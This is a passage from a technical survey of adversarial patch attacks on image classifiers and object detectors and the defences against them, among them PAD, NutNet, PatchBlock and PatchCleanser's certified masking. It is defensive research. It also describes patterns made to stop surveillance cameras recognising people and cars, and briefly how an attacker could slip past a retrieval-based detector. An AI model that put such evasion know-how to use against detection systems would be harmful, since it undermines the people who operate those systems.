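Generating patches with genuinely different patterns takes a long time. In *IPG* (Incremental Patch Generation), a conventional attack on the object detector YOLOv5 took 49.4 hours to produce one patch, because it optimised over more than 23,000 photographs until the patch stopped improving.

IPG draws a small random sample instead. Each photograph enters the sample independently with the same probability, so the sample size varies around a target such as 550. The program optimises the patch on that sample for 200 rounds while the step size shrinks, and saves the result. It then draws a new sample, resets the step size and continues from the saved patch. This produced 25 patches in 112.55 hours, or 4.5 hours each, about eleven times as fast as the conventional method. The patches were slightly weaker, with the object detector missing 60.0% of objects, compared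 with 66.9% under the conventional patch. Samples of 250 photographs halved the time and lowered the miss rate only slightly, to 57.9%.

IPG used its patches to retrain YOLOv5 itself, with patches on half of the images, rather than to train a separate patch detector. This makes it an example of robust training, but it is still relevant here because it tests how far training on a larger collection of patterns protects against new ones.

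| Share of objects missed, in percent | Random noise | Patches used in training | New patches made after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original YOLOv5 | 52.5 | 62.1 | – |
| Retrained with IPG patches | 17.8 | 16.2 | 58.8 |

The retrained model improved by 46 points against the 50 patches it was trained on. When the developers ran IPG again on the retrained model, the new patches made it miss 58.8% of objects, 3.3 points fewer than the original model had missed. *IPG* presents this as an improvement in the model's inherent robustness, but it is very small compared with the 46-point gain on familiar patches.

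Even the success on familiar patches is doubtful. On a strict version of mAP, the retrained model scored 46.8 on clean images but 75.5 on images with the training patches. Those patches covered more than a quarter of the picture, which should have made detection harder, so the two tests presumably used different photographs. The patched ones may have come from the training set.

The new patches were also adaptive, because the attack used the retrained model's gradients. The 58.8% therefore reflects both new patterns and an attacker who responds to the defence, and the experiment does not separate their effects. In practice an attacker would combine them too, and would have the advantage in computing time. The defender's 50 patches took about 225 hours on one graphics card, at 4.5 hours each, while the attacker needs only one that works.

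### Looking up known patches

A defender who keeps finding new patches would have to retrain the detector each time. Kazoom, Lapid and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Lag, RAG*, avoid retraining by storing known patches in a database and showing the closest matches to a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text. They built a database of 3,500 patch-image pairs in under four minutes, using six parallel processes.

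The patches come from earlier attacks, including one that produces natural-looking patches. The program pastes them onto photographs, divides each photograph into a 5 by 5 grid, and uses the image network CLIP to turn every cell that overlaps a patch into a list of numbers, E_d. It processes a new image in the same way and compares each of its cells, E_i, with the stored ones:

S(E_i, E_d) = (E_i · E_d) / (‖E_i‖ ‖E_d‖)

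This is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Cells that score at least 0.77 count as suspicious. The system then gives the vision-language model the new image, the most similar stored patches, and some photographs that contain them, and the model judges whether the new image has been attacked.

Kazoom and colleagues tested this on 400 images from *ImageNet-Patch*, half of them with a patch, so guessing would score 50%. On patches aimed at a ResNet-50 classifier, the best of their four vision-language models, Google's Gemini 2.0, scored 56% to 60% with no examples, depending on patch size. With two examples it scored 87% to 91%, and with four, 93% to 99%. More than four added little. Flagging images by similarity without a vision-language model scored only 59% to 63%.

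The examples may not be the only reason for the improvement. When Kazoom and colleagues compared prompts, a bare instruction scored 58%, and the full prompt with stored patches and attacked images scored 98%. A third prompt, which told the model to look for irregular regions before deciding, scored 91.25%. The printed version of that prompt contains no stored examples. If it is the version they tested, most of the gain came from telling the model how to look, which would help a defender whose database lacks the right patch.

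The system outputs only yes or no, so it cannot by itself give the downstream model a cleaned image. This also undermines the comparison with Segment and Complete and other removal defences in the same table. The table lists over 99% accuracy for the new system on the largest patches, although ResNet-50 reaches only 97.5% on clean images. The 99% is almost certainly the share of correct yes-or-no answers, while the removal defences have to recover the correct label. The suspicious cells could serve as a rough mask, but each one is a twenty-fifth of the image, and Kazoom and colleagues do not measure how well the cells cover a patch.

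They also tested the system on *APRICOT*'s photographs of printed patches, where Gemini 2.0 with four examples scored 94% to 98%. All 873 photographs contain a patch, so a system that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%.

Kazoom and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a representative database and can miss a patch that blends into a noisy background. They did not test whether the system would recognise a kind of attack left out of the database, and they report no attack on the system itself. An attacker with access to CLIP could add a penalty for similarity to known patches and try to keep every cell below 0.77. The system also takes about two seconds per image, which is too slow for a car or live video.

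### Patterns that the defender never sees

All these methods need examples of an attack, or at least a good guess about what it will look like. In August 2026, Bill Swearingen, founder of the security company SIXCYBER, presented a project designed to deny defenders those examples. His noRecognition patterns are meant to stop surveillance camera software from recognising people and vehicles, though the cameras still record them. He and the car channel Donut Media held a public test at the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas. They covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with one of the patterns and drove it past a camera made by Flock, whose licence-plate readers are common on American streets. According to TechSpot, Swearingen told TechCrunch, "We proved it was effective."

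The evidence for that is Swearingen's own account. Donut Media had not yet released its video when TechSpot published its report. Cluley (2026) reports in *An "invisible" car?* that Swearingen spent a year running 31 million tests to develop a reinforcement learning model, which learns by trial and error, to generate the patterns. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* notes that Swearingen's material contains little technical detail about why the patterns work.

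Fast Company Middle East reports that his website shows some examples but he keeps the strongest patterns offline so that camera operators cannot train their models on them. A vendor who trained on the published examples would have only the weaker patterns. He also sells a limited line of clothing, each item with a pattern generated for one person.

Patterns worn in public can't be kept completely secret, because cameras record them. An operator could train a detector on patterns collected from footage or from clothing it buys. But footage is useful only if someone notices that the software missed a car, and the clothing would provide a sample that lacks the strongest patterns. Even then, the detector would have to recognise new patterns from the same generator, and the results with held-out patches suggest that whether it could would depend heavily on which detector was used.

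Removal also works poorly on a car wrapped in an adversarial pattern. Even if a patch detector marked the whole pattern correctly, the fill step would paint over most of the car and leave the object detector little to find. An alarm that reports a suspicious pattern would be more useful to the operator here than a cleaned image.

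## Finding or covering patches without training on attacks

Detectors that learn from attack examples often miss patches that look different from those examples. A defence that uses no attack examples should cope better with unfamiliar patches if the examples are to blame, but should also fail on them if patches are hard to find by any method. Most defences of this kind still search for the patch, using either properties that every patch should have or a model of ordinary images. PatchCleanser instead covers every place where a patch could be.

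### PAD: two heat maps and a general segmentation network

In *PAD*, Jing, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose a defence for object detectors that needs no training of its own. It relies on two properties that they believe all patches share. A patch's content has little to do with its surroundings, because an attacker added it to the scene. Its image quality also usually differs from the rest of the picture, because it has a different origin. PAD makes a heat map for each property, combines the two, and uses a general segmentation network to find the patch's outline.

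For the first map, PAD slides a window across the image and compares it with the windows above, below, left and right of it. The comparison uses mutual information, a measure of how well the pixel values in one window predict those in another:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) · log₂( p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b)) )

Here p(a, b) is the share of positions where window A has the value a and window B has the value b, and p(a) and p(b) are the shares for each window alone. The average over the neighbouring windows goes into the map.

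The formula does not fit the theory well. A patch that has little to do with its surroundings should have low mutual information with them, but PAD treats high values as signs of a patch. *PatchBlock* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2026), a later defence that needs less computation, also reports that patches have abnormally high mutual information.

A likely reason is that the formula overestimates when a window has few pixels and many different values. If one window has the four pixel values 10, 80, 150 and 220 and the other has 200, 30, 90 and 160, every pair of values occurs once. All the shares are then 1/4 and the result is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, the highest possible, even if the values are pure noise. Two windows of uniform blue sky give 0. Larger windows reduce the error, but with 256 possible values per pixel, removing it would take many thousands of pixels. The first map may therefore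 mostly mark busy texture, in which case it could miss a smooth patch.

The second map uses traces of JPEG compression. JPEG converts small blocks of an image into frequency coefficients and rounds each one to a multiple of some step size. Suppose a photograph was saved with a step of 8 and contains a coefficient of 24. Compressing it again with the same step leaves 24 unchanged. A patch pasted in afterwards might have a coefficient of 27, which the compression rounds to 24, so the patch changes while the photograph around it stays the same. PAD compresses the image again at different quality settings and records the squared change at each pixel, averaged over the colour channels.

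PAD then rescales both maps to 0–255 and averages them with equal weight. It keeps the highest-valued fifth of the pixels in every image, whether or not there is a patch, which is about 34,600 pixels in a 416 by 416 image. A clean-up step then removes isolated specks and thin bridges between regions, and fills small holes. Jing and colleagues say this step erases most of the kept pixels on a clean image, because they are usually scattered.

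What remains is a rough area without a reliable outline. PAD gets the outline from the Segment Anything Model, which divides a picture into regions without knowing anything about patches. It blacks out a region if more than half of it is hot:

area(region ∩ hot area) / area(region) > 0.5

If the hot area covers 1,300 pixels of a 2,500-pixel patch, PAD removes the whole patch. By the same rule, PAD blacks out a person in a patterned coat if 4,500 of the person's 8,000 pixels are hot. This may be why PAD often masked people in Zheng and colleagues' photographs of printed patches.

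### PAD's results

Jing and colleagues tested PAD on 288 photographs of pedestrians. The table gives the mAP of Faster R-CNN, in percent. The attacks are a 100-by-100-pixel patch of DPatch noise in a corner of the image, three AdvPatch patterns and six naturalistic GNAP patterns. The AdvPatch and GNAP scores are each averaged over their patterns.

| | DPatch | AdvPatch | GNAP (naturalistic) |
|---|---|---|---|
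| No defence | 3.8 | 55.9 | 65.2 |
| Local gradient smoothing | 96.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 |
| Segment and Complete | 96.2 | 82.7 | 66.4 |
| Jedi | 94.2 | 63.0 | 67.5 |
| PAD | 96.3 | 87.1 | 83.5 |

Segment and Complete comes within five points of PAD on AdvPatch, but on the naturalistic patches it adds only 1 point, while PAD adds 18. PAD covered at least half of the patch in 31% to 81% of cases, depending on the pattern. Segment and Complete did so in fewer than 2% of cases for five of the six patterns. PAD therefore found some of the patches that Segment and Complete missed. These coverage figures don't count background that a defence covers by mistake, but PAD's mAP would not be high if it had blacked out most of the picture.

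Most of PAD's success in digital tests seems to come from the compression traces. Jing and colleagues tested PAD with another object detector, YOLOv8n, against five patches. The average mAP was 78.6 with mutual information alone, 84.0 with recompression alone and 84.4 with both. This weakens the evidence, because pasting a patch into an image file may leave a trace that a printed patch would not. When a camera photographs the patch and the scene together, both go through the same compression. Jing and colleagues expect the difference in quality between patch and scene to be smaller then, and write that mutual information works better on printed patches.

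On *APRICOT*'s photographs of printed patches, 2.27% of attacks succeeded against PAD. The share was almost the same against Segment and Complete, which had trained on other photographs from that dataset. Jing and colleagues also took 1,100 photographs of nine printed patches, six of them naturalistic. On these, PAD did best of the three defences tested, and Segment and Complete made no visible difference to the object detector's results.

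However, PAD is slow. Zheng and colleagues measured about 30 seconds per image, so one second of video at 30 frames per second would take about 15 minutes to process.

### NutNet: learning only from clean images

Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know You, But I Can Catch You*, also wanted to avoid attack examples, but they did train a network. Their defence, NutNet, is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short code and rebuilds the input from that code. They explain that an autoencoder trained only on clean images should rebuild a patch badly. A large difference between the original and the rebuilt version therefore marks a patch.

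This simple version has two problems. A patch usually fills only a small part of the image, so it may have little effect on the code for the whole image. An autoencoder can also sometimes rebuild things it never saw in training. NutNet addresses the first problem by dividing the image into blocks about the size of a patch and rebuilding each block separately. For the second, Lin and colleagues use "destructive training", which damages the network's ability to produce anything except ordinary content. They compare fooling it to getting a network that can only draw cats to draw a vehicle.

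NutNet makes some assumptions about patch size, because Lin and colleagues chose its block size from the patch sizes in earlier physical attacks, but it learns nothing about a patch's pattern. It has about 5,000 weights, compared with about a million in Segment and Complete's segmenter, and adds 8% to the object detector's running time.

Across six object detectors, NutNet raised AP from 49.3 to 72.6 under attacks that hide objects. It lowered AP from 80.1 to 2.0 under attacks that make detectors detect nonexistent objects, where lower AP is better. Lin and colleagues report a loss of 0.4% on clean images, less than the 3.3 points in the later benchmark.

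### Jedi and DIFFender

Jedi, from Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues (2023), in *Jedi*, looks for areas with high entropy, a measure of how varied the pixel values are. For a small window it is

H = −Σ p(v) · log₂ p(v)

where p(v) is the share of pixels with the value v. A window of four identical pixels has an entropy of 0, one with two values in equal numbers has 1 bit, and one with four different values has 2 bits.

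*SpaNN* (2025) gives Jedi's steps as pseudocode. Jedi computes the entropy around every pixel, sets a threshold using statistics from clean images, and discards everything below it. An autoencoder turns the remaining fragments into a more complete mask, and a second threshold decides which pixels to replace. Jedi inpaints these pixels, continuing the surrounding picture into the gap instead of painting it black.

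*Jedi* reports that its method finds 90% of patches on average and undoes up to 94% of successful attacks. Jing and colleagues got much worse results, even after adjusting its settings for some patches. Jedi covered at least half of the patch in only 27% to 36% of cases with GNAP patterns, and in 9% with the smaller DPatch noise. They suspect that its entropy settings are hard to choose, and they point out that these settings require prior knowledge of patches and that the shape completion depends on training data. Jedi therefore only partly avoids the need for attack examples.

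Entropy is also an ambiguous cue. Leaves and brickwork can have as much entropy as a patch, and a smooth patch may have little. Entropy doesn't depend on how the pixels are arranged, so shuffling the pixels in a window leaves it unchanged.

DIFFender (2024) adapts a diffusion model to the task with a small number of attacked images, so it too avoids attack examples only in part. Zheng and colleagues group it with NutNet because both look for differences between attacked images and the clean images that a generative model has learned. Broadly, DIFFender adds noise to the image and the diffusion model removes it. The result tends to look like an ordinary photograph, so a patch should change more than its surroundings. A naturalistic patch is hard for this approach to handle because it already resembles the output of an image generator.

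### PatchBlock on small devices

PatchBlock is meant for cameras, robots and other devices with little computing power. It divides the image into chunks with a moving window about 50 pixels wide and computes the mutual information between each chunk and its neighbours. Comparing each chunk with its neighbours instead of with the whole image cuts this step from about 250 to 60 milliseconds on a laptop.

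An isolation forest then picks out the most unusual chunks. It repeatedly splits the chunks into smaller groups and counts the splits needed to isolate each one. Unusual chunks need fewer splits. The standard method splits at random, but PatchBlock looks for split points that separate the values well, which takes fewer steps.

PatchBlock rewrites each chunk it selects as a sum of simple patterns and keeps only the strongest, enough to account for 85% to 90% of the information. This alters the chunk less than blacking it out would, which makes sense because every picture has a most unusual chunk, even if it has no patch.

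Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested PatchBlock on ImageNet classification with the attack used to make the toaster sticker. The attack cut a ViT classifier's accuracy from 83.85% to 0%, and PatchBlock raised it to 77.90%. A ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 79.45% to 3.0%, and PatchBlock raised it to 68.65%. PatchBlock took 0.07 seconds per image on a laptop's processor and 0.32 seconds on the smallest of three devices. In their comparison, Jedi took 1.13 seconds and used three times as much energy as PatchBlock.

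The person-detection results are much less certain. AP on one dataset rose from 14.28 to 92.86, with the same two values on all three devices. These values match 2 out of 14 and 13 out of 14, so the test may have included very few people. Chattopadhyay and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the defence, but they report no attack designed to evade it, and they did not test naturalistic patches.

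### How the approaches rank

The benchmark by Zheng and colleagues runs the same tests on most of these defences. The table gives the AP for finding people under hiding attacks, averaged over eleven object detectors, and the lowest AP for any combination of attack and object detector. The last two columns give the share of lost AP that each defence recovered, calculated from the averages for three noise-like attacks (T-SEA, TC-EGA and AdvPatch) and two naturalistic ones (GNAP and DM-NAP).

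| Defence | How it finds patches | Mean AP | Lowest AP | Recovered, noise-like | Recovered, naturalistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NutNet | autoencoder for clean images | 76.53 | 55.79 | 65% | 42% |
| PAD | two heat maps | 76.12 | 40.99 | 61% | 57% |
| NAPGuard | detector trained on attacks | 75.94 | 46.93 | 65% | 26% |
| Local gradient smoothing | fixed rule | 71.58 | 29.55 | – | – |
| Ad-YOLO | detector trained on attacks | 63.12 | 26.59 | 39% | 7% |
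| Segment and Complete | segmenter trained on attacks | 60.88 | 20.62 | 28% | 0% |
| Jedi | entropy | 58.85 | 18.96 | – | – |
| Zmask | unusually strong activity inside a network | 56.71 | 6.43 | – | – |
| DIFFender | diffusion model | 56.23 | 11.98 | 27% | −13% |

The average without a defence is 30.74. As with Segment and Complete, the gain over that figure may be overstated, but this does not affect how the defences rank.

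A defense's rank does not depend only on whether it learned from attacks. NutNet and PAD come first and second, but NAPGuard, which learned from attacks, is only 0.6 points behind NutNet. NAPGuard scores highest on five of the eleven object detectors, NutNet on four and PAD on two. Local gradient smoothing, a fixed rule that needs no examples, scores below NAPGuard but above the other two patch detectors that trained on attacks. DIFFender, which needs only a few attack examples, comes last.

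On naturalistic patches, the training data seems to matter more. PAD recovers nearly the same share of the loss as it does on noise-like patches, while NAPGuard's share falls from 65% to 26%. NutNet's share also falls, but less. These results support the view that training on attack examples is part of the problem. One reservation is that NAPGuard did worse than the other two even though its training set included some naturalistic patches. DIFFender, which relies on a model of ordinary images, lowered AP by 6 points under GNAP, so that approach doesn't guarantee protection either. A defence that doesn't train on attack examples still needs some cue that distinguishes a new patch from the image around it.

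Covering too much can also reduce detection accuracy. On YOLOv7, the attacks did little damage, leaving an average AP of 65.14, and adding NutNet lowered it to 63.66. NutNet is fast, however, and Zheng and colleagues rank it among the most efficient defences they tested. PAD was less affected than NutNet when they adapted their attacks to each defence, but it takes 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for live video.

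### PatchCleanser: covering every possible position

A detector can miss a patch, so *PatchCleanser* doesn't use one. It runs an ordinary classifier on many partly covered copies of the image and compares the predictions. If a mask hides the whole patch, the remaining pixels are all genuine and the classifier will probably be right. It is hard to tell which prediction is the right one, because the attacker influences all the others.

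The defender first needs a set of masks such that every possible patch fits completely inside at least one. For an image n pixels wide, an assumed patch width p and k masks per side, PatchCleanser calculates the distance s between neighbouring masks and the mask width m:

s = ⌈(n − p + 1) / k⌉,  m = p + s − 1

The brackets mean rounding up. For a 224 by 224 pixel image, a 32 by 32 pixel patch (2% of the image) and six masks per side, s is 33 and m is 64. The first mask covers pixels 0 to 63, and the second starts at pixel 33. A patch that crosses the first mask's right edge must start at pixel 33 or later, so the second mask covers it. The same calculation for the height gives a grid of 36 square masks, each covering about 8% of the image.

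In the first round, PatchCleanser runs the classifier 36 times, with a different mask each time. If all the predictions agree, it returns that label. This usually happens with a clean image, since a picture of a dog still shows a dog when one square is covered.

Suppose a patch makes the classifier label a picture of a dog as "cat". Most masks leave some of the patch visible, so most answers are "cat". One mask hides the whole patch and gives "dog", and another hides half of it and gives "fox". For each mask with a minority answer, PatchCleanser runs a second round, adding every mask in the set on top of it. With the "dog" mask, the patch is already hidden, so all the second-round answers should be "dog", and PatchCleanser returns that label. With the "fox" mask, one of the second masks hides the whole patch and changes the answer to "dog", so the answers disagree and PatchCleanser rejects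 "fox". If no minority label passes this test, PatchCleanser returns the majority label.

### Why agreement over all pairs is a proof

The proof starts from the clean image x with its correct label y. Suppose the classifier f gives the correct label under every pair of masks:

f(x ⊙ mᵢ ⊙ mⱼ) = y  for all i and j

When i = j, only one mask is applied. Suppose an attacker adds any patch of the assumed size, and let m* be a mask that covers it. Under m*, the attacked image and the clean image are identical, because the only pixels that differ are hidden. PatchCleanser can return a label at three points, and at each of them the label must be correct.

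If it returns a unanimous label after the first round, that label is correct, because the label under m* is y.

The defense cannot return a wrong minority label in the second round. At some point it adds m*, which hides the patch, to the mask that produced the wrong label. The result is identical to the clean image under the same two masks, and by assumption the classifier gives that image the correct label, y. The second-round predictions therefore do not all agree on the wrong label.

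Finally, PatchCleanser cannot fall back on a wrong majority label. If the majority label were wrong, m* would be one of the minority masks, since the classifier predicts y when m* is applied. It also predicts y when any second mask is added to m*, so PatchCleanser would have returned y in the second round.

In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) count the masked images to check. There are 36 with a single mask and, because the order of two masks doesn't change the picture, 36 × 35 / 2 = 630 with two different masks, which makes 666 in all. If the classifier labels all 666 correctly, no patch of the assumed size can change the answer, whatever its pattern or position, even if it was designed to exploit PatchCleanser itself.

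Checking this requires the correct label, so researchers do it on test images, and certified accuracy is the share that pass. No attack within the limits can lower accuracy below this figure, whereas accuracy measured under an adaptive attack is only an upper bound on accuracy under the strongest possible attack. On ImageNet with 2% patches and a ResNet classifier, PatchCleanser has a certified accuracy of 53.0%. PatchZero, also with a ResNet, scored 55.46% under its most damaging adaptive attack. That is only about 2.5 percentage points above PatchCleanser's certified accuracy, though the two systems used different versions of ResNet.

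### The price of the guarantee

With a stronger ViT classifier, PatchCleanser reached a clean accuracy of 83.9% on ImageNet, only 0.9 points below the undefended classifier. Its certified accuracy was 62.1% for patches covering 2% of the image. The 22-point gap between clean and certified accuracy comes from images that PatchCleanser labels correctly but that fail at least one of the 666 checks. These images are not necessarily vulnerable to an attack.

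If the real patch is larger than the defender assumed, it may not fit inside any mask, and the proof no longer applies. The defender can assume a larger patch, but the masks then hide more of the image. Certified accuracy with ViT falls to 46.1% for patches of 64 by 64 pixels and to 20.5% for patches of 112 by 112, which cover a quarter of the image.

Certified accuracy also depends on the shape and number of patches. To allow for any rectangle covering 1% of the image, from a thin strip to a near-square, the developers used masks based on six different rectangles. On 500 images, certified accuracy was 49.8%, compared with 68.2% when they assumed a square. For two square patches of 1% each, it was 45.8%. To defend against two patches, the method must check combinations of four masks.

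The repeated runs also take time. PatchCleanser with ViT took 672 milliseconds per image with 36 masks. Using fewer, larger masks cut this to 79 milliseconds but lowered certified accuracy from 62.2% to 44.3% on a sample of 5,000 images. *PatchCURE* (2023) adapts the method so it can mask the features inside a network instead of the image, which means the early layers don't have to be rerun for every mask.

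*PatchDEMUX* (2025) still calls PatchCleanser the state of the art among certified defences for classifiers that give one label per image. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, October 2026) reports ImageNet results for PatchCURE, PatchCleanser's successor. Against patches of 32 by 32 pixels, PatchCURE had a clean accuracy of 81.4% and a certified accuracy of 53.4%. Against patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which cover 0.5% of the image, its certified accuracy was 63.5%. Both figures for the larger patches are below PatchCleanser's original results, presumably in part because PatchCURE uses a modified network built for speed. In these tests, certified accuracy on ImageNet has not improved much since PatchCleanser appeared.

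### When the mask hides the answer

With PatchCleanser, the hard part is recognising a partly hidden object rather than finding the patch. In November 2026, Saxena and colleagues showed that this can be a serious problem, using 2,000 photographs of German traffic signs and assuming a patch that covered 2.4% of the image. With a normally trained ResNet-50, PatchCleanser's accuracy on clean signs was 96.1%, but its certified accuracy was only 4.8%.

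The reason is that many signs differ only in a small symbol at the centre, so a limit of 30 looks the same as a limit of 80 once a mask hides the digits. For a smaller network, each of the four central masks raised the error rate to 50–59%, while masks at the border raised it to only about 3%. None of the 651 speed-limit images passed all 666 checks.

Saxena and colleagues then trained the classifier on signs covered by random pairs of PatchCleanser's own masks, with extra weight on masks near the centre. The ResNet-50's certified accuracy rose to 60.0%, and its accuracy on clean signs with the defence fell to 93.7%. The proof still holds because PatchCleanser itself did not change. But the owner has to retrain the classifier, which removal defences are meant to avoid.

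They also attacked the undefended classifiers with real patches. On these attacks, PatchCleanser lowered accuracy from 76.6% to 74.6% with the normally trained network and raised it from 80.7% to 85.7% with the retrained one. The patches did not target the defence, and the guaranteed accuracy remains 60.0%.

ObjectSeeker, a masking defence for object detection, also compares results from many masked versions of an image. Zheng and colleagues tested it against a single T-SEA patch on YOLOv3. AP was 32.20 without a defence, 69.16 with ObjectSeeker and 87.42 with NutNet. ObjectSeeker protects only against attacks that hide objects, and the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of patches.

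Certified accuracy measures performance on a test set, but a camera operator would like to know whether a particular answer is safe. PatchCleanser cannot prove this for an image that already contains a successful patch, although it may return the correct label. Without the correct label, the natural check is whether the classifier gives the same answer for every masked version as for the uncovered image. This check fails because the classifier is wrong on the uncovered image but right when a mask hides the patch.

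Zhou and colleagues get around this by using up to four masks at once to distinguish clean images, images with one patch and images with two. Their system returned the right label with a certificate for 35.1% of ImageNet images successfully attacked with a 16 by 16 patch, while PatchCURE did so for none. The extra masks make the conditions harder to meet, and certified accuracy on clean images was 57.8%, compared with 63.5% for PatchCURE.
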